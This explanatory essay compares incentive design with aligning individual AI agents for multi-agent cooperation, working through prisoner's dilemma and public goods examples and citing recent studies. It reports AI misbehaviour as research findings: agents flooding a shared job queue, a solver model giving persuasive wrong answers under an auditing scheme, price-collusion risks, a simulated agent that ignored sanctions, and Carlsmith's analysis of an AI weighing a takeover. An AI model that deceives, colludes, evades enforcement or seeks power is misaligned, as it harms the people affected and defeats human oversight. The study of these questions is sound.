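# Getting AI agents to cooperate: designing their incentives or aligning each agent

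## The problem and the two ways of tackling it

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that plans a step towards a goal, carries it out using tools, observes the result and repeats. People and companies delegate work to such agents, and agents with different owners have begun to interact in markets and over shared resources. Each agent may do its job well for its owner while the owners as a group end up worse off. Cooperative AI, the field that studies how to avoid this, draws largely on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

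*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case. Many people's assistants send requests to the same online service, which can handle only so many at a time. An assistant can send requests as fast as possible to finish its own user's work sooner, or it can hold back so that the service stays quick for everyone. If too many assistants send requests as fast as possible, the service slows down for all of them. The assistants don't know one another and have no way to agree on a norm, and they act too fast for users to approve each decision.

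The case is hypothetical, but milder and harsher versions of it exist. Willis and colleagues point to programs that collected training data for language models and overloaded some small code-hosting websites until they went down. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests yielded 117 accepted jobs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly than its test agents did, so the figure is better treated as an illustration than a forecast.

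Trade between agents is at an earlier stage. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each offered a book and sent an agent to haggle for another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes retailers whose pricing agents react to competitors' live prices many times a day. It also describes agents negotiating with Walmart's suppliers, though people still negotiate for the suppliers.

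### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Game theorists simplify cases like the shared service to a two-player game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two assistants, A and B, each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. Each can cooperate by holding back or defect by sending as many requests as possible. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
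|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so B defects too. Each ends up with 1, although each would have had 3 if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. A player who switched to cooperation would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. The table has no other equilibrium, because from mutual cooperation either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, and where only one player defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Better reasoning would not change this outcome, because neither player has made a mistake. According to Tewolde's *A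 Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, recent language models consistently defect when they play such games once.

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. One user doing this is a nuisance to the restaurants, but if every diner's assistant did it, hardly anyone could book a table.

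The standard model for more than two players is the public goods game. Each of *n* players has one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The total contributed is multiplied by a factor *k* and divided equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Willis and colleagues set *k* at 2. With four players, if everyone contributes, each ends up with 2. If one player keeps its unit, the other three units become 6 and each player receives 1.5, so the free-rider ends up with 2.5 and the contributors with 1.5. If nobody contributes, each player ends up with 1.

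A player who contributes a unit gets back only *k/n* from it, and so loses 1 − *k/n* whatever the others do. The dilemma holds whenever *k* lies between 1 and *n*. The loss grows with the size of the group, from half a unit among four players to more than 0.99 of a unit among 256, the largest group that Willis and colleagues tested. Their players also see only how many others contributed in the previous round, so they cannot retaliate against a particular free-rider.

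### What "aligned" can mean

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) uses the word more broadly, allowing it to cover anyone an AI system affects. The narrower use distinguishes those an agent works for from those it takes into account, and much confusion about whether "aligned" agents would cooperate comes from conflating the two.

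In the most common commercial sense, an aligned agent is faithful to its own user. This faithfulness does not change the prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs in the table are what the two users want, two perfectly faithful agents both defect, and each user gets 1. Hammond and colleagues conclude more generally that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict when those actors' interests diverge. However, users who care about other people have different payoffs to begin with, and a faithful agent would act on that concern if the user had conveyed it.

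An agent can also be aligned in the sense of caring about everyone affected. Suppose each agent maximizes its own user's payoff plus *w* times the other user's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting 5, so the agent cooperates if *w* is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting 1 + *w*, so it cooperates if *w* is above 1/4. An agent with *w* above 2/3 therefore cooperates in either case, and if both agents do so, the dilemma is gone. In the public goods game with *k* = 2, the weight needed on each other player's payoff rises with group size, from 1/3 among four players to just under 1/2 among 256, but never reaches 1/2.

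If only A's agent cares about both users equally, and B's agent is faithful only to B, then A's agent cooperates and B's defects. The two users together get 5 instead of 2, but A gets 0 and would have been better off with a selfish agent.

The most demanding sense of "aligned" is that all the agents share one objective. If both agents maximise the sum of the two payoffs, they rank every outcome the same way (6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if one defects, 2 if both do), so their goals do not conflict. They can still choose incompatible actions despite having the same goal, a failure that Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. Caring about everyone affected is a weaker condition than sharing an objective, because two caring agents may each favour their own user somewhat or disagree about what is good for everyone else.

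How much such a remainder matters depends on the game. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a game in which even a very small remainder is ruinous. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus, which is 4 for picking the lower number, 2 for a tie and nothing for picking the higher. If both pick 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The other's best reply is then to drop to 5, and this continues until both pick 0. That is the only equilibrium, and it gives the worst possible service. The bonus is large relative to a scale of 0 to 7, but the same thing happens on a much longer scale, where the bonus is relatively tiny and the agents' objectives almost coincide. Conitzer and Oesterheld chose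 the game to show that this can happen, and it doesn't establish how many real interactions are like it.

### Changing what agents face or what they want

The two main responses to social dilemmas among agents are incentive design and direct alignment. Incentive design changes the rules, information or payoffs of an interaction so that cooperating serves the aims the agents already have. Direct alignment uses training or instruction to change each agent's aims or its disposition to act, so that the agent cooperates.

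As an example of incentive design, suppose that A and B face the same payoff table but make a binding agreement that a player who defects pays the other 3. A lone defector now keeps 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. A player facing a defector now gets 3 by cooperating but only 1 by defecting, since two defectors' payments cancel out. Any payment above 2 makes cooperation the better reply to either move, even though both agents remain as selfish as before. The rule does need an enforcer to see who defected and collect the money, and much of the argument about incentive design concerns this enforcer.

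Tewolde, who takes this approach, calls such an addition to a game a cooperation mechanism if it makes cooperation an equilibrium without changing the agents' preferences. Tewolde compares contracts, repeated play with the same partner, reputations that follow agents to new partners, and mediators to which agents can delegate their moves.

Direct alignment changes the weight *w*, or gives the agent habits that have the same effect. Its simplest form is an instruction. Willis and colleagues, for example, told models to devise "altruistic" or "prosocial" strategies and compared these with strategies from models told to be "selfish". Developers can also train a disposition into the model, such as an aversion to unequal outcomes, which Hammond and colleagues say has improved cooperation in simpler learning systems. Incentive design and direct alignment can both reach an agent as text. A notice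 that defectors will lose access to a platform is incentive design because it describes a consequence, while a prompt to consider the other users is direct alignment.

### Who controls which lever

The choice between the approaches is often not a free one, because few parties can use both.

| Party | What the agents face | What the agents want |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owner | Sets the terms of entry, keeps records of conduct, can charge or exclude | Has little influence over agents that others build |
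| Model developer | Has little say over most places where its agents operate | Trains the model on which many users' agents run |
| User or deploying organisation | Can choose where its agent deals and make agreements with counterparties | Instructs its own agent but nobody else's |
| Government | Can impose penalties and liability, or require shared records | Can set requirements for training and deployment within its jurisdiction |

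Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. An organisation that runs every agent can change the agents and the rules at will, or even replace separate agents with a single one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated groups of 4 to 16 researchers who shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The groups did better with one agent serving everybody than with an agent for each researcher. Rival firms are unlikely to accept a shared agent. When several organisations meet on a shared platform or under an agreement, each governs its own agents, and the platform or agreement governs how the agents interact. On the open internet, there may be no governing authority.

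This division is the practical argument for designing incentives on shared platforms, because their owners can write rules for agents they cannot retrain. Hammond and colleagues doubt that modifying agents' objectives will help much where self-interested companies develop the agents independently. In favour of aligning each agent, Reid and colleagues note that organisations that deal with one another are likely to rely on the same few commercial models. A change in how one large developer trains its model could then alter how agents behave on both sides of many transactions.

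Incentive design also has a gap where nobody owns the place where agents interact. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) distinguish agent markets that someone designs from those that emerge without a designer. They judge that the present course leads to a vast market of the second kind, closely tied to the human economy. Rules for such a market would have to come from governments or from agreement among many parties.

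### Where the two approaches part

A platform can set good rules for agents that developers have also trained to be considerate. The disputes are about which approach can produce cooperation when the other is weak or missing.

A mechanism can make cooperation an equilibrium without making it the only one. Tewolde acknowledges that even when a cooperative equilibrium exists, a language model may not recognise it or act on it. An agent that already cares about the other users may need less help reaching that equilibrium.

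The main doubts about direct alignment are whether it can reach every agent and whether it will last. In an open system, some participants will use agents that nobody has taught to cooperate, and the arithmetic above shows that agents that care about others lose out when they meet them. Selection pressure, the tendency of better-scoring agents to be copied or used more, could then drive the considerate agents out. Whether this happens depends partly on the scoring rules, so a cooperative disposition may need a mechanism to protect it.

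It is also uncertain how many failures among real agents are social dilemmas. In the shared-budget simulation by Paliskara and colleagues, the share of one model's agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and lower participation went with lower scores. Doing nothing is hard to describe as a selfish strategy, and neither better payoffs nor more concern for others would obviously fix it.

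Finally, cooperation can itself be harmful. Sellers' agents collude when they cooperate to keep prices high at their customers' expense. A mechanism that helps agents keep agreements may also help them keep an agreement like this, whereas an agent that gave real weight to everyone affected would count the customers' losses. People dispute whether anyone can train such an agent and keep it in use when a less scrupulous one earns more, as much as they dispute whether anyone can be trusted to write and enforce a mechanism's rules.

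## The case for designing the incentives

Most defenders of incentive design agree that developers should make each agent safe, but doubt that this would settle how agents with different owners treat one another. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay written with Harry Law, Bariach (2026) describes a hundred fishing boats whose crews hear over the radio that whales are near. Ninety captains turn back, some out of concern for the whales and others for fear of a fine. Ten carry on and come home with a catch, and the ninety have to decide what to do next time. Bariach expects AI agents to face this choice without the fines and reputations that restrain captains, and wants people to invest as seriously in the incentives between agents as in aligning each one.

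### Rules for agents that nobody can retrain

Whoever runs the place where agents meet has to deal with agents whose aims other people chose. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore object to two common ways of making models more cooperative: prompting them to adopt a prosocial persona and fine-tuning them on moral decisions. Both rely on users or model providers being ethical enough to use them, and an owner who profits when its agent defects has little reason to. Tewolde and colleagues prefer cooperation mechanisms because these are "morality-agnostic" and can work among selfish agents too.

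Faithful agents still need a way to settle conflicts between their users, and *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes a market for this. Suppose two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. Each would have a budget of virtual currency to spend for its user. One could give up the booking for a payment and spend it on a request that matters more to its user. The assistants wouldn't need to care about each other's users or agree on who deserves the room.

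A designer who cannot set the agents' aims often does not know them either. Incentive compatibility, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced in 1972, addresses this problem. Rules are incentive compatible if each participant does best by acting on its true preferences, so that the designer gets the intended result while participants pursue their own interests. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two greedy agents who must share a cake when their host wants equal shares. The host rules that whoever cuts the cake chooses second. The cutter expects the other agent to take any larger piece, so it cuts the cake in half.

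The second-price auction applies the same idea to hidden preferences. Suppose two assistants, A and B, want the only free slot on a busy service. The slot is worth 10 to A's user and 7 to B's. The higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid. If both bid honestly, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If A bid 8 instead, it would still pay 7, and if it bid 6, it would lose the slot. B could win by bidding 11, but would then pay 10 for something worth 7. Honest bidding is the safest policy whatever the other assistant bids, and the slot goes to the user who values it more, even though the platform knew neither value beforehand.

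Zhang and colleagues also draw on the revelation principle. If some set of rules produces an outcome in equilibrium, there are rules that produce the same outcome with honest reporting as an equilibrium. A designer can therefore consider only rules that make honest reporting an equilibrium without excluding any achievable outcome, but the principle does not guarantee that any rules will produce the outcome the designer wants.

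A designer of incentives doesn't need to control what agents want, but must still control who takes part and be able to collect payments in something the participants value. Tewolde and colleagues note that such payments are often impossible, for instance when an item has sentimental value to its owner and would be worth less to anyone else. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user the same starting budget, but acknowledges that more capable agents may bid more cleverly and that people without agents would need to be represented in some other way.

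A further difficulty is that agents can be copied. Gurney (2026) points out in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that familiar economic institutions suit participants who learn skills instead of copying them and who each persist as one person. Gurney simulated three ways to treat a copy of an agent's competence: as a new independent supplier, as extra licensed capacity that adds no participant, and as a split of one economic position into successors that inherit some of its obligations. If every participant received an equal budget and copies counted as new participants, an owner could multiply its budget at will by making copies.

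Some of the main proponents of designing incentives do not rely on incentives alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes market design the first of four layers of defence, alongside baseline safety for each agent, monitoring and regulation. It also proposes separating the market from the open internet and giving agents outside data only through vetted gateways. This assumes that somebody can close the market and so control entry to it.

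### How small a difference in aims can do harm

Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that "aligning individual agents is not sufficient", even if developers align every agent almost perfectly. They support this with the quality game described earlier, in which a joint service is only as good as its worse part. An agent's payoff is the lower of the two picks, *q*, plus a bonus *b* if that pick was its own, or *b*/2 for a tie. People care only about *q*. With qualities from 0 to 7 and a bonus of 4, each downward step changes the payoffs as follows.

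| Both agents pick | Each gets | An agent that drops by 1 gets | Its partner then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | (no lower pick) | |

The same pattern holds at the levels between 5 and 1. Dropping raises the agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3. Unequal picks are not stable either, because the agent with the higher pick gains 2 by lowering it to match the other. The only stable outcome is for both agents to pick 0, where each gets 2 instead of 9. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms to end up there too if they consider only the learner's own payoff.

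In the lecture slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer brings the agents' aims closer together. The agents choose qualities from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and the bonus is 22. If both agents pick 100, each gets 111. If one drops to 90, it gets 112 and its partner gets 90. The agents again undercut each other down to zero, where each gets 11.

If both agents pick *q*, each gets *q* + *b*/2. If one agent drops by a step of size *s*, it gets *q* − *s* + *b*, a gain of *b*/2 − *s*. Undercutting therefore raises an agent's payoff only if the bonus is more than twice the step, however long the scale is. With steps of 0.01 on a scale of 100, a bonus of 0.03 is enough. Every agent's payoff is then within 0.03 of the quality of the service, yet the only equilibrium is still zero.

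The result is less robust to changes in the rules. If the bonus in Conitzer's longer version were 18 instead of 22, dropping from 100 to 90 would lower an agent's payoff from 109 to 108. Both agents picking 100 would then be an equilibrium, but so would every other pair of equal picks, including both picking 0, so the agents would still have to coordinate on a good one. A platform could get the same effect with the bonus still at 22 by offering only three grades of service, say 0, 50 and 100. This supports incentive design, since wider gaps between grades remove the gain from undercutting without changing the agents' aims.

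Concern for the other agent can also stop the collapse. Suppose each agent gives its partner's payoff a weight *w*. In the longer version, an agent that undercuts gains 1 but its partner loses 21, which the agent counts as a loss of 21*w*, so any weight above 1/21 makes the top picks an equilibrium. In the shorter version, the weight must exceed 1/3. As the steps become very small relative to the bonus, the required weight approaches 1, where each agent cares about its partner as much as itself. The game is therefore strong evidence that nearly aligned agents can fail together, but it does not show that modest concern for others is always useless.

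The collapse also depends on agents following a long chain of tiny gains. With steps of 0.01, there are 10,000 drops from top to bottom, each worth 0.005 to the agent that makes it. An agent that ignored such small gains would stay near the top. Game theorists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma. In his slides, Conitzer asks whether human cognitive limits prevent some disasters of this kind. Current language models may lack this protection, since most of those Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in a short version with four possible picks.

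Real failures that resemble the quality game are harder to find. In a talk on Conitzer and Oesterheld's paper, Conitzer described two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon. One set its price slightly below its competitor's, the other set its price at about 1.27 times its competitor's, and the price of a book about fly genetics rose to around $24 million. The case shows that simple programs can interact to produce an absurd result, but it is weak evidence for a problem that only better incentives can solve, because neither seller gained and a price cap in either program would have prevented it.

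### Agents as their owners' moves

An owner may replace an agent that would sacrifice payoff for others. If two owners each choose between an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects, the owners themselves face the prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by deploying the defector.

This suggests a test for any proposed set of agents. The agents should produce a good outcome for their principals, and no principal should gain by deploying a different agent while the others keep theirs. If both conditions hold, the arrangement needs no outside enforcement, because no principal has a reason to abandon it. Agents instructed to cooperate whatever happens fail the second condition.

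Tewolde and colleagues doubt prosocial prompts and fine-tuning for a similar reason. They model users who switch to whichever language model scores best, and they cite earlier research in which learning programs that optimised their own payoffs in one-shot dilemmas tended to end up defecting. They conclude that simple ways of making models prosocial "may not be robust to real-world incentives and increasing capabilities". When they added cooperation mechanisms to the games, the same pressure towards higher scores made cooperation more common. Conitzer leaves the matter more open, asking in his slides whether prosocial inclinations are a "genuine solution" or "wishful thinking".

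Some cooperative agents do pass the test. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe games in which each owner submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, each owner gets 3. An owner who submits anything else meets a defector and gets at most 1, so neither wants to switch. However, two programs written for this same purpose would defect against each other if they differed by a single character.

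Oesterheld devised a more tolerant program that cooperates outright with a probability of 1%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs always cooperate, because each chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. An owner who switched to a program that always defects would get 5 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04 instead of 3. In the talk, Conitzer called cooperation through readable code "very theoretical and probably very brittle". The example still shows that self-interested owners can have reason to keep a cooperative agent, if its cooperation depends on what the other agent will do.

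Owners must still settle on compatible agents. Two companies might each train agents that share fairly with copies of themselves, one by taking turns and the other by splitting every gain equally. Each company's agents could cooperate stably with each other but treat the other company's way of sharing as a violation to be punished. The owners can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on the rules their agents will follow, at least when the stakes are high.

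The argument assumes that owners choose agents by payoff and can switch to one that earns them more. Owners who care about the people their agents deal with may not want to switch. Others may be unable to, if only a few developers sell capable models and all of them have trained their models to cooperate. Competition then acts mainly on the developers, and its strength depends on whether customers leave a developer whose agents earn them less.

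### Training rewards as a choice of equilibrium

In a related proposal, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply incentive design to training. They start from the economist Gary Becker's account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of punishment. They train two models together. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to flag the answer for closer examination, which takes extra resources. Earlier training may have given the solver a tendency towards persuasive but wrong answers. The researchers represent this tendency as an extra reward, Ω, for misbehaving.

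Let *D* be the difference between what the solver earns for behaving well and what it earns when caught misbehaving. The solver is indifferent between behaving well and misbehaving when the probability of an audit is Ω/*D*. The auditor earns *c* for catching misbehaviour, loses *a* for each audit and loses a further *f* for a false alarm. It is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the solver behaves well with probability (*c* − *a*)/(*c* + *f*). If Ω is smaller than *D* and the auditor's rewards make catching misbehaviour worthwhile, these two probabilities form the only equilibrium.

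Suppose Ω is 1, *D* is 4, *c* is 4, and *a* and *f* are both 1. The auditor then checks a quarter of the answers, and the solver behaves well 60% of the time. Doubling *D* to 8 strengthens the deterrent, but the auditor responds by checking only one answer in eight, so the solver still behaves well 60% of the time. The designer can improve the solver's behaviour by changing the auditor's incentives instead. Raising *c*, the auditor's reward for a catch, from 4 to 9 makes the solver behave well 80% of the time.

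Designing the rewards thus amounts to choosing the equilibrium the two models should reach. In practice they may not settle there, because training generally does not move towards that equilibrium and stay at it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a third program that keeps adjusting the rewards according to how well the pair serves the person in charge. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced false answers in programming tasks by 52% compared with their best baselines. On a separate coding benchmark, the reduction was 32% compared with a fixed reward for right and wrong answers.

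These results support using incentives to train agents more than using them to govern agents that other people control. One principal controls both models and can change their weights, but a platform owner cannot change the weights of its visitors' agents. The method also combines the two approaches, because the designer uses payoffs during training to produce a lasting change in the model's disposition.

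### If the designer's own aims are bad

Rules that work without moral agents also work for an immoral designer. In the cake example, a host who wanted one agent to have everything could let that agent both cut and choose first. Agarwal and colleagues' method likewise starts with how much the person in charge values each outcome. Their example assigns 1 to a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 to an error it catches and −1 to an error it misses. A company that profited from confident falsehoods could give missed errors a high value instead, and the same method would search for rewards that produced more of them.

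One safeguard is to let participants see the rules and refuse them. The mechanisms that Tewolde and colleagues study leave every player free to act as it would have in the original game. Any mediator must disclose in advance what it will do in every case. In their experiments, the agents propose and vote on the contracts and mediators, so no outside designer chooses the terms.

The right to refuse protects participants only against terms worse than having no deal. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require both agents to cooperate, penalise defection heavily and make B pay A 1.8. A would get 4.8 and B would get 1.2. B would still do better by accepting, because without the contract both agents defect and B gets 1. If B's owner can take its agent to another platform that offers an even split, B can insist on 3. If there is only one platform, the platform's owner can give nearly all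 of the gain from cooperation to whichever side it favours.

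## The case for aligning each agent

The political scientist Robert Axelrod is best known for showing how selfish players can cooperate, but he also advised societies to "teach people to care about the welfare of others". Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, quote this advice and work out how much players need to care about each other in different games. Defenders of direct alignment want developers to teach AI agents to care about others too, so that an agent treats other agents' users well even when no rule or penalty makes it.

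### How much concern is enough

Suppose an agent gives weight *a* to the other user's payoff and 1 − *a* to its own user's. At *a* = 0 it is selfish, and at *a* = 0.5 it counts both users equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, it values its choices as follows.

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other cooperates** | 3(1 − *a*) + 3*a* = 3 | 5(1 − *a*) + 0*a* = 5 − 5*a* | *a* ≥ 0.4 |
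| **Other defects** | 0(1 − *a*) + 5*a* = 5*a* | 1(1 − *a*) + 1*a* = 1 | *a* ≥ 0.2 |

An agent with *a* above 0.4 cooperates regardless of what it expects the other agent to do. This is the earlier cut-off of 2/3 in another form, since 0.4 is two-thirds of 0.6. The agent does not have to be impartial, since at *a* = 0.4 it gives up one unit of its own user's payoff only if the other user gains at least 1.5.

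An agent with weaker concern, such as *a* = 0.3, cooperates against a defector but defects against a cooperator. If two such agents meet and neither randomizes, the stable outcomes have one cooperating and the other defecting, so each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) argues that cooperation can depend more on players' beliefs about each other's altruism than on how altruistic they are. In this game, those beliefs stop mattering once *a* exceeds 0.4.

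Other games require more or less concern. In one that Apt and Schäfer analyse, each cooperator loses 1 and gives every other player 2. With two players, an agent will cooperate only if it counts the other's payoff at least half as much as its own. With eleven players, one-twentieth is enough, because ten others benefit. In the public goods game, larger groups require more concern, because the group divides each contribution among its members.

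Apt and Schäfer also study a commons in which each player takes a share of a resource and benefits less from it the more the group takes in total. The group does best if it takes half the resource, but the players take exactly that much only if each values the others' payoffs as much as its own. Lesser concern still helps. Ten selfish players get about a third of the best possible total, while ten who value each other player's payoff half as much as their own get about 92%.

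### Cooperation without an enforcer

The derivation does not rely on a later round, a record of conduct or a penalty, so an agent with enough concern for the other party cooperates even with a stranger it will never meet again, when nobody can see what it does and no platform or court could punish it for defecting. Incentive design can do little in such encounters.

Under the agreement described earlier, a defector pays the other player 3. If the enforcer catches only half of all defectors, a selfish agent facing a cooperator expects to pay 1.5 and keep 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The agreement deters it only if the chance of being caught is at least two-thirds. The prospect of future business also stops deterring a selfish agent once it expects the relationship to end. An agent with *a* above 0.4 cooperates in all of these cases.

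The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* distinguishes agents that follow a norm to avoid the consequences of breaking it from agents that follow it regardless. Both may behave the same while the norm is enforced, so an agent's good conduct on a well-policed platform is poor evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

To deter an agent, a penalty must also matter to it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model, that could intimidate, punch and rob one another or set fire to buildings. In one study, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and a proven report took influence points from the offender. One agent, whose profile told it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. In its reasoning, it treated reports as further conflict rather than as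 a penalty.

The penalties in that study were also too weak. An act of intimidation could earn the offender 80 points and a proven report took away 210, but the agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if nearly every report was proven, the expected loss was about 69 points, less than the offender could gain. The study does not show that the agent would have ignored a larger penalty.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish others raised people's final contributions to a common fund by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered those of language-model agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) offers a possible reason. Rewards such as performance pay assume self-interest, which an AI agent may lack, and giving an agent self-interest could make it harder to align. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues instead that liability or the seizure of assets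 will influence any competent agent with goals, even one trained to give the law no moral weight, once it learns of these consequences and sees that they help or hinder its goals. But a designer who does not know an agent's goals may have trouble choosing a penalty that affects them.

Models that reason more may respond more strongly to incentives. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tested models in prisoner's dilemmas where one player moves after seeing the other's choice. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated as first mover at least 94% of the time under each of six sets of payoffs. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, as expected of selfish players who meet only once. Penalties should work better on such agents, but the agents should also notice sooner when nobody is enforcing the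 penalties.

### Agents that can escape the penalty

A more capable agent may be harder to catch. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. To deter it, the payment for defecting multiplied by the chance of being caught must be at least 2. If the agent can hide nine defections out of ten, the payment must be at least 20. Deterrence also requires that someone can force the agent to pay.

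In the essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Joe Carlsmith examines the extreme case of an AI deciding whether to seize power. The AI weighs what it would gain, its chance of success, the consequences of failure, what it would have to do along the way, and how good its best alternative is. An AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could succeed easily in many ways has little reason to fear failure. Its inhibitions also matter less, because it can look for a route that avoids whatever it objects to. Training an AI to refuse particular actions might therefore protect people little better than penalties would. For people to be safe, the AI would also have to prefer a world in which it had not taken over.

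Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that rapid progress could produce such an AI, but thinks people may be able to avoid this, partly with the help of other capable AIs. He also thinks good motives need not be the only safeguard. Societies do not expect people to behave well with unlimited power. They make crime difficult and teach children that it is wrong, and both affect the crime rate. Defenders of incentive design can likewise argue that if people need both character and law, occasional failures are no reason to give up penalties.

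Alignment and incentives can also make up for some weakness in each other. An agent with *a* = 0.3 doesn't care enough about the other player to cooperate with a cooperator without an incentive. It will cooperate if it expects to pay the other player at least 1.25 for defecting, whereas a selfish agent must expect to pay at least 2. If the payment is 3, the enforcer needs to catch about 42% of defectors, compared with 67% if the agents are selfish.

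Enforcement can also block an action instead of punishing it. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, software that refused all four criminal actions prevented every crime, regardless of the agents' goals. They designed the software and favour this kind of external control, but they acknowledge that it cannot assess what a permitted message means to its readers. Agents could still mislead one another or conspire against a third, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues consider alignment and monitoring necessary against such harms.

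### What if everybody did that?

Concern for others gives little guidance when one agent's action makes no noticeable difference. Suppose a new hook lets people catch more fish. The fish in a lake can survive if a few people use it, but will die out if many do. Someone who considers only the effect of her own hook may find no harm in using it.

Moral psychologists have studied another way to decide, called universalisation. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine et al., 2020) describes it as asking what would happen if everybody felt free to do the same. If most people around the lake want the hook, letting everyone use it would wipe out the fish, so even the first person should not use it. If hardly anyone else wants it, she may go ahead. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, both adults and children make judgements consistent with this reasoning. Universalisation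 is related to contractualism, the moral theories in which right and wrong depend on what the people affected could agree to.

*Designed to Cooperate* (2021) proposed machines that consider what action they would want all of them to take. Lu and colleagues use a formula for a partly universalising agent. Apart from the formula's terms for inequality, the agent gives weight *κ* to the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does, and 1 − *κ* to the payoff it actually expects. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − *κ*) + *κ* = 5 − 4*κ*, so the agent cooperates if *κ* is at least 0.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3*κ* and defecting is worth 1, so *κ* must be at least 1/3. The calculation does not include the other player's payoff. When the players have different roles, such as buyer and seller, acting alike means following the same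 plan for both roles.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried universalisation with language-model agents that shared a fishery. They added a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a certain amount. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites the experiment as evidence that universalisation makes outcomes more sustainable. However, the statement also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which would help even a selfish agent that wanted fish to catch next month.

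An agent that must work out the limit itself has to estimate how many others would want to do the same and what would follow. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) describes this as a demanding calculation that needs a lot of information. According to the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), the psychologists Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna plan to measure how reliably current agents reason about rules and agreements. The Centre cites research in which leading models changed their moral judgements in up to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. If agents judge the same action differently, universalisation will not lead them to a common rule.

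### When only some agents care

The most practical objection is that every developer would have to take part, because a single exception can do most of the harm. In two of the studies by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the agent with the conflict-seeking profile committed about 90% and 86% of the crimes.

Aligning only some agents can still help. Suppose agents from a large population meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. If none cooperate, the average payoff is 1. If half do, it is 2.25, and if all do, it is 3. Each additional cooperator raises the average, but defectors get more of the gains. When half the population cooperates, defectors get 3 and cooperators get 1.5.

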